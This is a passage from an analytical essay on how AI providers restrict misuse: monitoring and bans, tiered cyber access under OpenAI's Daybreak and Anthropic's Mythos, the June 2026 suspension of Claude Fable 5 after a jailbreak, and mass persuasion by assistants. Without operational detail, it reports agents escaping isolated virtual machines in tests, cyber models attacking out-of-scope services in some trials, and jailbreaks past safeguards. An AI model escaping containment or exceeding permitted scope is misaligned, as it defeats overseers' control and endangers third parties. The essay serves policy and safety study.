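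A report to the police in June 2025 might not have prevented the shooting either. The police would have needed grounds to act, and eight months is a long time to keep watching someone. But the ban was a poor substitute for a report. Banning a fraudster takes away a useful tool, but banning a person who may become violent mainly stops the provider from seeing what else they write, and does not make them less dangerous.

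The ban did not keep the shooter off ChatGPT, because she had a second account. OpenAI had a system meant to recognise banned users who return, but it discovered this account only after her name became public. An oracle team would notice if an operator it had dismissed came back under another name.

### What monitoring costs other people

Monitoring reduces users' privacy, because enforcement staff have to read some private conversations and governments can request the records that the staff rely on. OpenAI received 794 government requests for user data in the first half of 2026, up from 309 in the previous six months. Some were for account details and others for conversations. OpenAI disclosed data in response to 209 of the earlier 309 requests, but only one of ten emergency requests.

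Monitoring may also deter people who need help from asking for it. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse* explains that ChatGPT steers users who talk about harming themselves towards support, while plans to harm others go to a human reviewer and possibly to the police. Someone frightened by their own violent thoughts may say nothing because they don't know how a reviewer would interpret them. Providers can't count these people from their records, because they leave no messages. OpenAI recognised a related danger when it told the Globe and Mail that a surprise visit from officers could distress a young person.

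Providers also ban some people by mistake. Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans in the first half of 2026, about 0.4% of the total. The true number of mistakes is probably higher, because more than 96% of banned accounts never appealed. If unappealed bans were wrong as often as appealed ones, about 1.2 million accounts lost access unfairly, though that estimate is almost certainly too high because a spammer with a hundred accounts has little reason to appeal. The success rate of appeals more than tripled in six months, which suggests either that Anthropic made more mistakes as it banned more accounts or that it became more willing to admit them.

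A ban often inconveniences determined misusers least. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an influence operation, probably Russian, that returned after an earlier ban and used ChatGPT to write prompts for other companies' video models. In its 2026 report of the same title, OpenAI acknowledges that such groups may use different AI models at different stages of their work. A provider could make it harder to return by asking everyone for identity documents, which Anthropic already requests in some cases. But that would further reduce the privacy of people who have done nothing wrong, and banned users could still use other providers' models.

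### Learning from real misuse

Despite these drawbacks, monitoring has one large advantage: a provider can learn from the people it catches. An investigation can reveal what someone was trying to do, which safeguards failed and what similar accounts might look like, whereas a refusal leaves the provider with one suspicious question. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) covers an influence operation whose accounts asked ChatGPT to polish their internal work reports, and those reports revealed the group's security precautions.

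After the GTG-1002 campaign against 30 organisations, Anthropic improved its cyber classifiers and began building systems to detect automated attacks earlier, which can help protect other organisations. It also used its study of the 832 banned accounts to update the classifiers and probes that detect high-risk behaviour.

Providers learn how to improve their restrictions from testers they pay to attack their safeguards as well as from detecting misuse after the fact, although some people credit only detection. Providers can fix the weaknesses testers find before anyone gets hurt. But testers cannot supply evidence of what real misusers want, how patient they are and which other tools they combine with the model, so providers get that evidence mainly from monitoring.

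By September 2026, the method Anthropic had first seen in GTG-1002 had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, from state agencies to lone individuals, and anyone could download software that reproduced much of it. The bans ended one group's campaign on Claude, but other attackers could still use the method.

How much a provider learns also depends on the crime. Fraudsters and hackers try repeatedly, so investigating one case can help a provider stop the next. OpenAI had one account from the Tumbler Ridge shooter to judge in June 2025, and it learned that its judgement was wrong only after eight people were dead. With a biological weapon, the first case a provider learned from might be an attack that killed a million people.

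## Tiered access: giving more to verified users

Under tiered access, a provider checks people in advance and gives verified users answers or models that it withholds from the general public. Bans, by contrast, usually come after someone has asked for something harmful. Of the measures providers use, tiered access most resembles choosing operators for an oracle, although it admits far more people.

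Tiered access builds on an idea described in *Structured Access* (2022), by the AI governance researcher Toby Shevlane. Instead of publishing a model, the developer keeps it on its own servers and lets people use it remotely. The developer can then limit what people do with the model, and users can't alter it to remove the limits. Public assistants such as ChatGPT already work this way. Because every question passes through the provider's servers, the provider can also set different limits for different people.

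Tiered access helps with dual-use questions. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", a request that could come from a programmer who wants to fix the flaws or an attacker who wants to exploit them. If the provider knows that the user works on a bank's security team, a defensive purpose is much more likely, though not certain.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in ten people who ask for a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) is an attacker. If a check passes 90% of the defenders and 1% of the attackers, about one in 800 verified users will be an attacker. The provider could then answer verified users and keep refusing everyone else. The benefit disappears if attackers can easily borrow a verified user's account.

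### One request, several answers

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (May 2026) gives examples of how its models' replies vary with the user's level of access. In the first, a user asked for a working exploit to demonstrate a published flaw in React, software that many websites use. For the general public, GPT-5.5 either flagged the chat as a possible security risk or declined and offered safer help, such as a tool to check for affected versions. For a verified defender, the same model wrote the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server to test it on.

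The second request was to use the exploit on a live website to run a command that only reports what system the machine runs. GPT-5.5 declined, even with verified access. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version trained to refuse less, wrote the tool and tested it on a local server.

The user did not say who owned the website. OpenAI allows customers to test only systems they own or have permission to test, but the model could not determine from the request whether the user was complying. At this level, the provider relies mainly on its earlier check of the customer and the customer's promise to follow the rules.

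### From Trusted Access to Daybreak

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot in February 2026. Individuals could verify their identity automatically to get fewer refusals, and a few invited organisations could use more permissive models. In April, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced an expansion to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, which could examine compiled programs for flaws without their source code, and made it available only to vetted security firms, organisations and researchers.

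By June OpenAI's scheme had three levels: GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards, GPT-5.5 with trusted access, and GPT-5.5-Cyber. Defenders still complained, and according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), many were getting high refusal rates from all the leading models. In August OpenAI reorganised the scheme to have two levels, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, above the public one.

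The two levels change different safeguards. When OpenAI launched Blue, it removed the system-level safeguards around GPT-5.6 Sol, its general-purpose model, but left the refusals that the model had learned in training. Red customers got GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to refuse less. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) includes a test of how often each version completed advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or combining several flaws into one attack:

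| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue made almost no difference on these requests, so the model's own training must account for nearly all the refusals. The test leaves out the more ordinary work that Blue is meant for, such as analysing malware, where removing the outer safeguards may help much more. It also measures models' willingness to help rather than their skill. GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on one of OpenAI's other tests, apparently because it sometimes wrote shorter, less detailed reports.

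### Who qualifies, and for what

OpenAI has kept changing the details. By the end of November 2026, the levels were as follows.

| | Public | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | No application | Adults, companies and governments | Organisations; individuals only by exception |
| What OpenAI checks | Nothing specific to security work | Identity or organisation, intended work and account security | The same, with stronger verification and separate approval |
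| General models with fewer refusals | None | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Those four, plus the GPT-6.1 models, GPT-6 Astra and the GPT-6.2 models |
| Specialised security models | None | None | GPT-5.6 Cyber; GPT-6 Cyber with a further approval |
| Intended work | Reviewing and repairing one's own code | Analysing malware, responding to break-ins, sorting flaws by urgency | Authorised attacks on a system to test it, and developing exploits |

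An individual who wants Blue needs a paid plan and a physical security key, a small device that confirms sign-ins. According to OpenAI's instructions, setting up the account for Daybreak disables passwords and codes sent by email or text message. The applicant then verifies their identity, but completing every step does not guarantee approval. Organisations may have to describe their security work and how they plan to use the models.

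An approved customer sees fewer refusals only after its administrator chooses which employees or projects get the extra access. A user may also have to switch it on for a particular request, and in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, it is off by default. These steps limit accidental use, but they also mean OpenAI approves the organisation while somebody else chooses most of the people who ask the questions.

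Some refusals remain at every level. In May, OpenAI said it still blocked activities such as stealing passwords, deploying malware and breaking into other people's systems, even for verified defenders. Customers also may not resell their access or build it into a product for outsiders. They do not automatically get "zero data retention", under which OpenAI does not keep their conversations. Misuse would be much harder to investigate if a provider kept no records of its most permissive service.

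### Astra and the Critical threshold

Tiered access became more important to OpenAI as its models got better at hacking. Its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets its capability thresholds, has High and Critical levels for cybersecurity. In February 2026, OpenAI first released a model it treated as High, and on 1 September it designated GPT-6 Astra its first Critical model.

OpenAI defines a model as Critical if it can do either of two things. The first is to find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, important systems and develop working exploits for them, all without human help. The second is to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

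Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into exploits. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built another test from 20 more recent flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol there too, and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led tests, it broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. These results come from OpenAI, which had little reason to exaggerate a danger that delayed the release of a model it wanted to sell.

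OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced Astra on 3 September as the company's most capable broadly deployed model. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. According to Fortune (2026), only a handful of partners were to have full access to its cyber abilities at first. OpenAI planned to extend full access through Blue, but as of 21 November it still required Red. By 30 November, Blue users could also have it if their organisation had Red approval. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra remained limited to Red.

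OpenAI added another level in November with GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for security research. It rated this model Critical too and offered it only to selected Red customers. GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks in a test of attacks on remote computers, while Astra with Blue access refused them all, according to ANI's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026). GPT-6 Cyber failed only one task, so the test apparently had about 20.

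The Next Web pointed out in August that OpenAI's framework "does not govern who gets the keys". A Critical rating requires the company to have stronger safeguards, but it does not determine whether a particular bank, consultant or student should have access to the model. OpenAI decides that under separate rules, which it can change at any time.

### Anthropic's narrower route

Anthropic began with a much smaller group. In early April 2026, the company restricted Claude Mythos Preview to members of a programme called Project Glasswing, after the model quickly found thousands of security flaws in tests. AFP's *Anthropic Expands Access To Powerful Mythos AI Model, India Among New Participants* (2026) puts the first group at around 50 partners, mostly American companies. They included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the security firm CrowdStrike.

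By late May, the partners had used Mythos to find more than 10,000 serious weaknesses. In June, Anthropic gave access to about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries, including power and water companies, hospitals and phone networks. Most of the newcomers ran software that millions of other organisations depended on. Anthropic declined to name them, so outsiders could not judge whether it had chosen well.

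Later that month, Anthropic had one model in two forms, Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, for approved users. Reuters' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (2026) reported that more than 100 American companies and institutions would get Mythos 5 back after the US government partly reversed an order suspending both forms. Many of them belonged to Glasswing, which Reuters described as having about 100 members. That number is hard to reconcile with AFP's figures, unless many of the organisations Anthropic invited had not yet joined or Reuters counted only the best-known ones.

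Offering one model in two forms saves the cost of training a second, but anyone who gets past Fable's safeguards reaches the same underlying model that Mythos users have. Astra has the same weakness, because Red customers use the public model with fewer refusals. Jailbreaking Astra does not give an attacker access to GPT-6 Cyber, which is a separately trained model. OpenAI says GPT-6 Cyber outperforms Astra on most cyber tasks even when Astra does not refuse. Withholding a separate model therefore protects whatever the extra training added, but the public model's abilities still depend on its refusals and classifiers for protection.

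### Verified users and oracle operators

OpenAI says that "thousands" of security professionals use Daybreak, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. They are a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's users, but too many for anyone to know personally. Unlike an oracle's operator, a Daybreak customer explains the intended work once, in an application, and can then ask thousands of questions without a colleague's approval.

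Human reviewers could conceivably read every request from verified users. If 5,000 users each sent 100 requests a day, about 1,000 reviewers could read them all, spending a minute on each. A provider could also review only the requests made at its highest level of access, where there are fewer customers and the possible harm is greatest. But security work often consists of long automated tasks, and a reviewer might not be able to judge one step in a minute.

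Verified users also work outside the provider's premises. Armstrong wanted an oracle in a bunker, whereas Daybreak customers connect the model to their own tools and decide how closely to supervise it. OpenAI recommends running it in an isolated environment, but this may not be enough. In OpenAI's controlled tests, agents using GPT-6 Cyber and other models escaped from isolated virtual machines and ran code on the host computers. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reports that the company used these findings to patch software and tighten its network restrictions. A customer with a smaller security team might not respond as quickly.

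OpenAI has also trained its security models to stay within the limits that a user sets. When tested without special instructions, GPT-6 Cyber avoided attacking a service outside the permitted scope in 99.93% of trials, compared with 94.49% for GPT-5.6 Cyber. That is about one violation in 1,400 trials, down from one in 18. This protects outsiders from a model that exceeds an honest user's instructions, but a dishonest user can claim that the target is in scope.

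Daybreak covers only cybersecurity, so it does not help the nurse who needs to know a digoxin dose. A hospital could vouch for its nurses much as a bank vouches for its security staff. This might work well for digoxin, since one wrongly approved person could do only limited harm. Extending it to dangerous pathogens would be much riskier. A software maker can repair a flaw after a verified user leaks it, but nobody can fix the human body's vulnerability to a pathogen in the same way. The harm from a single mistaken approval could therefore outweigh the benefits of thousands of correct ones.

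### How the wrong person gets in

More users mean more chances for access to reach the wrong person. The formula used earlier for the risk of an oracle persuading one of its operators also applies here. Suppose each approved user, whether a person or an organisation, has an independent 1% chance a year of losing control of their access. With 50 users, the chance of at least one loss in a year is 39%, and with 200 it is 87%. A scheme with 5,000 users would have about 50 losses a year on average, so it has to limit the damage from each one as well as try to prevent them.

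Stolen credentials are the most familiar way for verified access to reach the wrong people. A physical security key makes it much harder to steal an account with a fake sign-in page, because the thief cannot copy the device. It gives less protection to software that connects using an API key, which is only a string of characters and can be copied. The criminals who attacked other organisations with Claude had stolen an API key. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI accepts requests only from network addresses that the customer has listed, so a thief would also need to get inside the customer's network or persuade someone there to help.

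A security key cannot stop the legitimate owner from misusing the account. Red customers include people whose job is to break into systems. A dishonest employee among them would already have the skills to misuse access, and their harmful requests would look much like their normal work. Monitoring might reveal an unusual target, but only if the provider knows which targets the employer has authorised.

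Automated approval has a similar limitation. In April, OpenAI said it wanted to verify people and their intended uses in more automated and objective ways. Software can check that a passport is genuine and belongs to the applicant, but it can't tell from a passport how the applicant will use the access. Someone with no criminal record could pass and then misuse the access, and a government that wanted access for its spies could set up a respectable-looking security company. Human reviewers might ask better questions about such a company, but they would take longer and could favour applicants from firms they had heard of.

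A provider could also check that the user controls the target. Companies that issue security certificates for websites ask an applicant to prove control of the site, for example by placing a particular code on it. OpenAI could ask the same of a user who wanted to test a live website. This would have dealt with the second React request, where the right response depended on who owned the site. The check would not work for a copy of somebody else's program, which a researcher and an attacker can both examine on their own computers.

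Intermediaries make it harder to know the user. OpenAI's *Daybreak models are now available on AWS* (2026) announces access to both levels through Amazon's cloud service, and OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes a partner programme that puts its cyber models into security companies' products. Both arrangements bring the models to defenders who might never have applied for access. But OpenAI had warned in April that it may know less about the user, the setting and the purpose when people reach its models through another company's platform.

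### Who may defend themselves

In April, OpenAI said it was neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Small companies, volunteer programmers and local hospitals all have systems to protect, and a provider cannot know in advance which of them will be attacked. OpenAI therefore wanted to use clear criteria, such as identity checks, instead of choosing defenders one by one. In a policy paper that month, OpenAI argued for equipping trusted defenders faster than their adversaries could adapt.

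One argument for Anthropic's slower approach is that it gives defenders a head start. If the makers of the most widely used software get the model first, they can repair flaws before attackers have a comparable model. Anthropic said that a successful attack on any one of the organisations it added in June could affect more than 100 million people. Because the makers of the most important software get access first, each additional user adds less defensive benefit but may add as much risk of a leak as earlier users did.

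Which approach is better depends largely on who has to fix the problem. When Mozilla fixes a flaw in Firefox, its users are protected as soon as they update, without needing access to the model. A few dozen well-chosen partners can therefore protect many people. But a hospital with a badly configured network, or a firm responding to a break-in, has to do the work itself, so neither gains much from a model that only large technology companies can use.

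OpenAI's practice has moved somewhat closer to Anthropic's. In August it said that both Blue and Red were open to approved individuals as well as organisations. By November individuals could no longer apply for Red, and even organisations with Red access needed further approval for GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI also considers an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which gives it wide discretion and probably favours large firms. Some independent researchers complain that Blue's limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed.

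Both companies also have commercial reasons for their positions. Fortune reported that OpenAI saw sales for cyber defence as a critical source of revenue, which gives it a reason to admit many customers. Critics accused Anthropic of exaggerating the threat from Mythos to attract attention, and the company filed for a stock-market listing in June. Companies that tested Mythos later supported the claims about its abilities, so the accusation now looks weaker, but a restricted model can still be good publicity.

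A provider can also use the model on other people's behalf. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 serious new flaws in Firefox and to develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. They sent Mozilla evidence along with proposed repairs, and gave the Linux maintainers 304 critical findings with candidate patches. The Linux project reportedly cost $1.2 million, about $1,270 per working exploit.

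This is close to the original oracle scheme, in which a small team questions the machine, checks the answers and gives other people only the useful part. It works for Firefox and Linux because anyone can read their code. OpenAI's researchers cannot do the same for a hospital's private software unless the hospital gives them access, and many hospitals would rather use the model themselves than let outsiders in.

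## The June 2026 suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released one model in two forms, Claude Fable 5 for the public and the less restricted Mythos 5 for approved users. On 12 June, after Amazon researchers reported a way past Fable 5's cyber safeguards, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using either model, and Anthropic shut both down for everyone. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, an analysis by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the ban the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier AI model.

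### Three days on the market

In the weeks before the release, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), none of them found a universal jailbreak. The company warned at launch that perfect resistance was probably impossible. It also required customers to let it keep their Fable data for 30 days so that it could investigate any jailbreaks.

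On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials about its researchers' findings. At least five other companies called that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that at 1 p.m. the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat. The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

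The order, a letter from commerce secretary Howard Lutnick, required Anthropic to get a licence before making either model available "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted by NewsTimes (2026). Under American export law, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as sending it to that person's home country, so the letter also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

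Lawyers doubted that the department had this power. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three official opinions, issued between 2009 and 2014, that remote use of cloud software is not an export. The legal dispute is about whether providing a model's replies counts as exporting the model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* observes that a Fable user receives only the model's replies, not its code or parameters. The government could respond that a rival can copy some of a model's abilities by collecting enough replies. But existing rules do not treat giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program as an export, even though a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct its source code. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June.

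### How serious the jailbreak was

Anthropic argued that Amazon's researchers had found a narrow jailbreak, meaning one that unlocked a specific behaviour but not many others. In its first statement, it said that the demonstration it had reviewed identified a few minor, known software flaws, which other public models could find without any bypass. It said that new releases across the industry would essentially stop if governments withdrew models over jailbreaks like this.

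Anthropic later gave a slightly more serious account, acknowledging that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. It then tested other models on the same tasks. Several less capable ones, including Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws, and every model tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the researchers had reached only the probably harmless requests that made up its safety margin.

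Administration officials objected to Anthropic's conduct as well as to the jailbreak. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), one official said the company had known a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway. A source familiar with the administration's thinking said Anthropic had at first dismissed the report as "not a real issue", while a source close to the company denied that it had refused to resolve the matter. The two sides had already quarrelled over Mythos. The White House said an organisation with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party had received access to it, and the source close to Anthropic said the company had since revoked that access.

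Anthropic's comparison with weaker models did not persuade the government. An official told Axios that other models were not a national security threat because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. On this view, a hole in Fable 5's safeguards is more worrying than the same hole in GPT-5.5's because it exposes greater capabilities, even if the first people to get through it found nothing unusual. That concern is reasonable, but whether it applied here depends on how far a skilled attacker could have extended the method, and Anthropic's account mainly covers what Amazon's researchers obtained with it.

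Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told Congress in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reports that he said the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) makes such assessments. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the department's own experts thought highly of the safeguards whose weakness had prompted the order, though Anthropic does not say when they formed that opinion. Kessler also said other departments had not formally reviewed the order, because letters of this kind do not require it.

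Most outside security experts who spoke publicly sided with Anthropic. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risks beyond those of other public models, including Chinese ones, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*. Katie Moussouris, who heads the security firm Luta Security, read the report itself and said the model had given the researchers the kind of help defenders need. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that an open letter Stamos organised had more than 80 signatures within two days and nearly 150 by 16 June.

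These experts had interests of their own, since many work for companies that use such models, and Moussouris got the report from Anthropic. They also could not assess any secret evidence the government may have had. But on the evidence outsiders could examine, Anthropic had the stronger argument about this jailbreak.

### Approved customers first

On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to organisations listed in an annex to a second letter. Foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic could use it. The list included federal agencies as well as American companies (Bove, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time" (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). Fable 5 stayed offline, so Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards,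 came back first. That order makes sense if the main worry was unknown users, because everyone allowed to use Mythos 5 was identifiable and had a known employer.

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol the same day, also for a small approved group. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says OpenAI had shown the government its plans and the model's capabilities, and was starting with a limited preview at the government's request. About 20 customers had approval. OpenAI told the government who they were but did not name them publicly.

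OpenAI complied but said this kind of access process should not become the "long-term default", arguing that it kept the best tools from ordinary users, businesses, cyber defenders and partners abroad. It accepted the limits because it thought they offered the surest route to a wider release within weeks. OpenAI assessed Sol as below the Critical level for cybersecurity. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the model had found flaws and some building blocks of an attack, but had not built a complete working exploit by itself.

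The request to OpenAI came under an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June. The order invited developers to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release, and expressly ruled out a compulsory licence. Quartz (2026) noted that a list of government-approved customers went beyond that voluntary review. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reported that the Democratic congresswoman Lori Trahan complained that officials were deciding "company by company" who could use the newest models, without any law or oversight.

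OpenAI released Sol to the public on 9 July. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that a White House official disputed that the government had given the release a "green light", saying the company did not need one. Anthropic had previously said that it had explicit government approval to release Fable 5. But Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the path in the executive order. After the suspension of Anthropic's models, another developer would have found it hard to treat a government request as optional.

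### What changed when Fable 5 returned

Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. According to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), Lutnick's letter cited Anthropic's commitments to look for and deal with security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future models, and to report malicious activity.

Anthropic's own list of commitments is more detailed. For models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, it promised government testers early access to both the model and its safeguards, with Anthropic staff working alongside them. It also promised to tell officials promptly about serious jailbreaks, share its threat reports before publishing them, set aside staff and computing power for joint research, and help develop a voluntary standard for the industry. Some of this extended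 work the company had been doing with the government for nearly two years.

The main technical change was the new classifier. Its success rate of more than 99% applies only to the method in Amazon's report, so it does not measure how well the classifier would handle other methods.

When this classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the request goes to Claude Opus 4.8 instead. In Anthropic's own tests, Opus 4.8 was one of the models that could find the same flaws and produce the same exploit demonstration. If the help Amazon's researchers received was dangerous, rerouting the request was a poor remedy unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards refused it, and blocking the help added little safety if it was harmless. The classifier would do more good if the same method could also have unlocked abilities that only Fable 5 had, but Anthropic says it had seen no sign of that.

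Anthropic also set up a team to monitor reports of important jailbreaks around the clock, and a programme for outside researchers to submit them. This addressed one of the officials' complaints, that the company had been slow to take Amazon's report seriously.

Lutnick reserved the right to bring the controls back if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane points out that Lutnick's letter contained no criteria for doing so and no promise of notice, a hearing or an appeal. Axios' *Lutnick* (2026) reports that he said in September that the administration trusted Anthropic because "They've done what we asked". A government can reasonably want a company to cooperate, but cooperation does not show how hard the company's safeguards are to break.

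### When a screen has failed

The dispute was hard to settle because nobody had agreed beforehand on what would count as a failure. Question restriction has to withstand people who try to get past it, but that requirement does not specify how many of them may succeed or with which questions.

If any bypass counted as failure, every public assistant would have to close, since the UK AI Security Institute has found a way past the safeguards of every system it has tested. A standard that counted only universal jailbreaks would have cleared Fable 5 in June. It would have counted against GPT-5.6, for which the Institute found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing, though OpenAI worked to block them before the public launch. The government's measures hardly followed this standard, since Anthropic had to withdraw Fable 5 over a narrow jailbreak while OpenAI only had to delay GPT-5.6.

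A standard based on universality also has a serious gap, because it would allow a jailbreak that worked for a single question even if the answer let someone shut down a power grid.

Anthropic's other argument compared the jailbroken model with tools that people already had. This is closer to what matters, because a bypass that gives an attacker nothing new does little harm. But the standard loosens whenever a competitor releases a poorly protected model, and two providers could each correctly excuse a leak by pointing to the other's. A government applying the test would also need to check rival models every time somebody reported a jailbreak, as Anthropic did over two weeks.

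The severity scale that Anthropic began drafting with Amazon and others combines several of these considerations. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the company published a fuller draft in early July and invited criticism. On this scale, Amazon's method would probably score low for how much it added to an attacker's abilities. That result would be convenient for Anthropic, but it is not a reason to reject the scale. A larger problem is that a score does not determine when a provider must withdraw a model, or who may order it to. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a law to set out a fair and transparent process based on technical facts.

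### A rule about people nobody can identify

The order of 12 June restricted access by nationality, which Anthropic had no reliable way to check in real time. A user's location would not have been enough, because the order also covered foreigners inside the United States, such as a French engineer in Seattle who was not a permanent resident. Anthropic could have asked users to declare their citizenship, but a foreign spy would have lied.

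Many requests also reach a model through other companies' software. Greenberg Traurig lists internal business tools, automated agents and code-management systems that can send requests on behalf of foreign employees or contractors. Even if Anthropic had checked every account holder's passport, it would not have known who was using a customer's software at a given moment.

Anthropic also had no time to check passports. It said it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people. Checking just 100 million of them between the letter's arrival and the shutdown would have required nearly 6,000 checks a second. Without checks, the company could either leave the models open to people the order barred and risk prosecution, or close them to people the order allowed.

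An oracle's supervisor could have carried out the same order in minutes by checking each operator's citizenship and excluding those the order barred. The list of 26 June gave the Commerce Department a similar roster, though it named organisations and left them to identify their staff. A listed company's foreign employees could use Mythos 5, so nationality was no longer the test for those staff. Such a list could not have restored Fable 5 to the general public. To allow that, the department had to drop its restriction on users and accept tighter limits on what Fable 5 would answer.

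## Influence on a billion users

The early oracle proposals addressed the danger that a machine would talk one person into something drastic, such as connecting it to a network. That danger depends on the strongest effect the machine can have on any one gatekeeper, which Yudkowsky's AI-box experiments tried to show. A public assistant could instead shift the opinions of many people slightly in the same direction. This danger depends on the average effect multiplied by the number of users, so it can be large even if the assistant persuades nobody of anything dramatic.

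Suppose ChatGPT changed the views of 0.1% of its 1.2 billion weekly users on some political question. That hypothetical share would be 1.2 million people, and the other 99.9% would have no reason to think anything had happened.

Screening users' questions does not stop an assistant from slanting its answers. If a user asks whether rent control works, the assistant might give four sentences to the arguments in favour and two to the arguments against. The question is harmless, and every sentence of the answer may be true. The slant appears only in the average of thousands of such answers, so a classifier that scores one exchange at a time would miss it.

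The six conditions for question restriction also assume that the asker might harm somebody else. When an assistant influences its users, the asker is the person affected, so vetting or banning askers would achieve nothing. Some of the rules for oracles did protect the asker, including the short list of permitted answers and the ban on long conversations, but public assistants have dropped both.

### Errors that cancel and errors that add

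People got bad political advice before AI assistants existed, but from many different sources. Suppose a million voters each ask an adviser about two candidates, and bad advice makes 2% of them switch. If every voter has a different adviser, and each adviser is equally likely to favour either candidate, about 10,000 voters switch in each direction, and the two groups typically differ by about 140 votes. If all the voters ask one adviser who favours the first candidate, all 20,000 switch to that candidate. Each voter's advice is no worse than before, but the effect on the result is about 140 times as large.

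The gap widens as the audience grows, because the imbalance left by independent errors grows only with the square root of the number of people. For 1.2 million changed minds, the typical imbalance would be about 1,100. Real advisers' errors are only partly independent, since newspapers and relatives also copy one another's opinions.

AI assistants can give many users the same wrong answer without anyone intending it. Before the October 2025 parliamentary election in the Netherlands, the Dutch data protection authority compared four chatbots with two established online voting guides. *AP warns* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025) reports that the chatbots put either the far-right PVV or the left-wing GroenLinks-PvdA first in more than 56% of cases, whatever the user asked. For one chatbot the share was over 80%. According to the University of Amsterdam (2025), several other parties hardly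 ever appeared, even when a voter's positions matched theirs perfectly.

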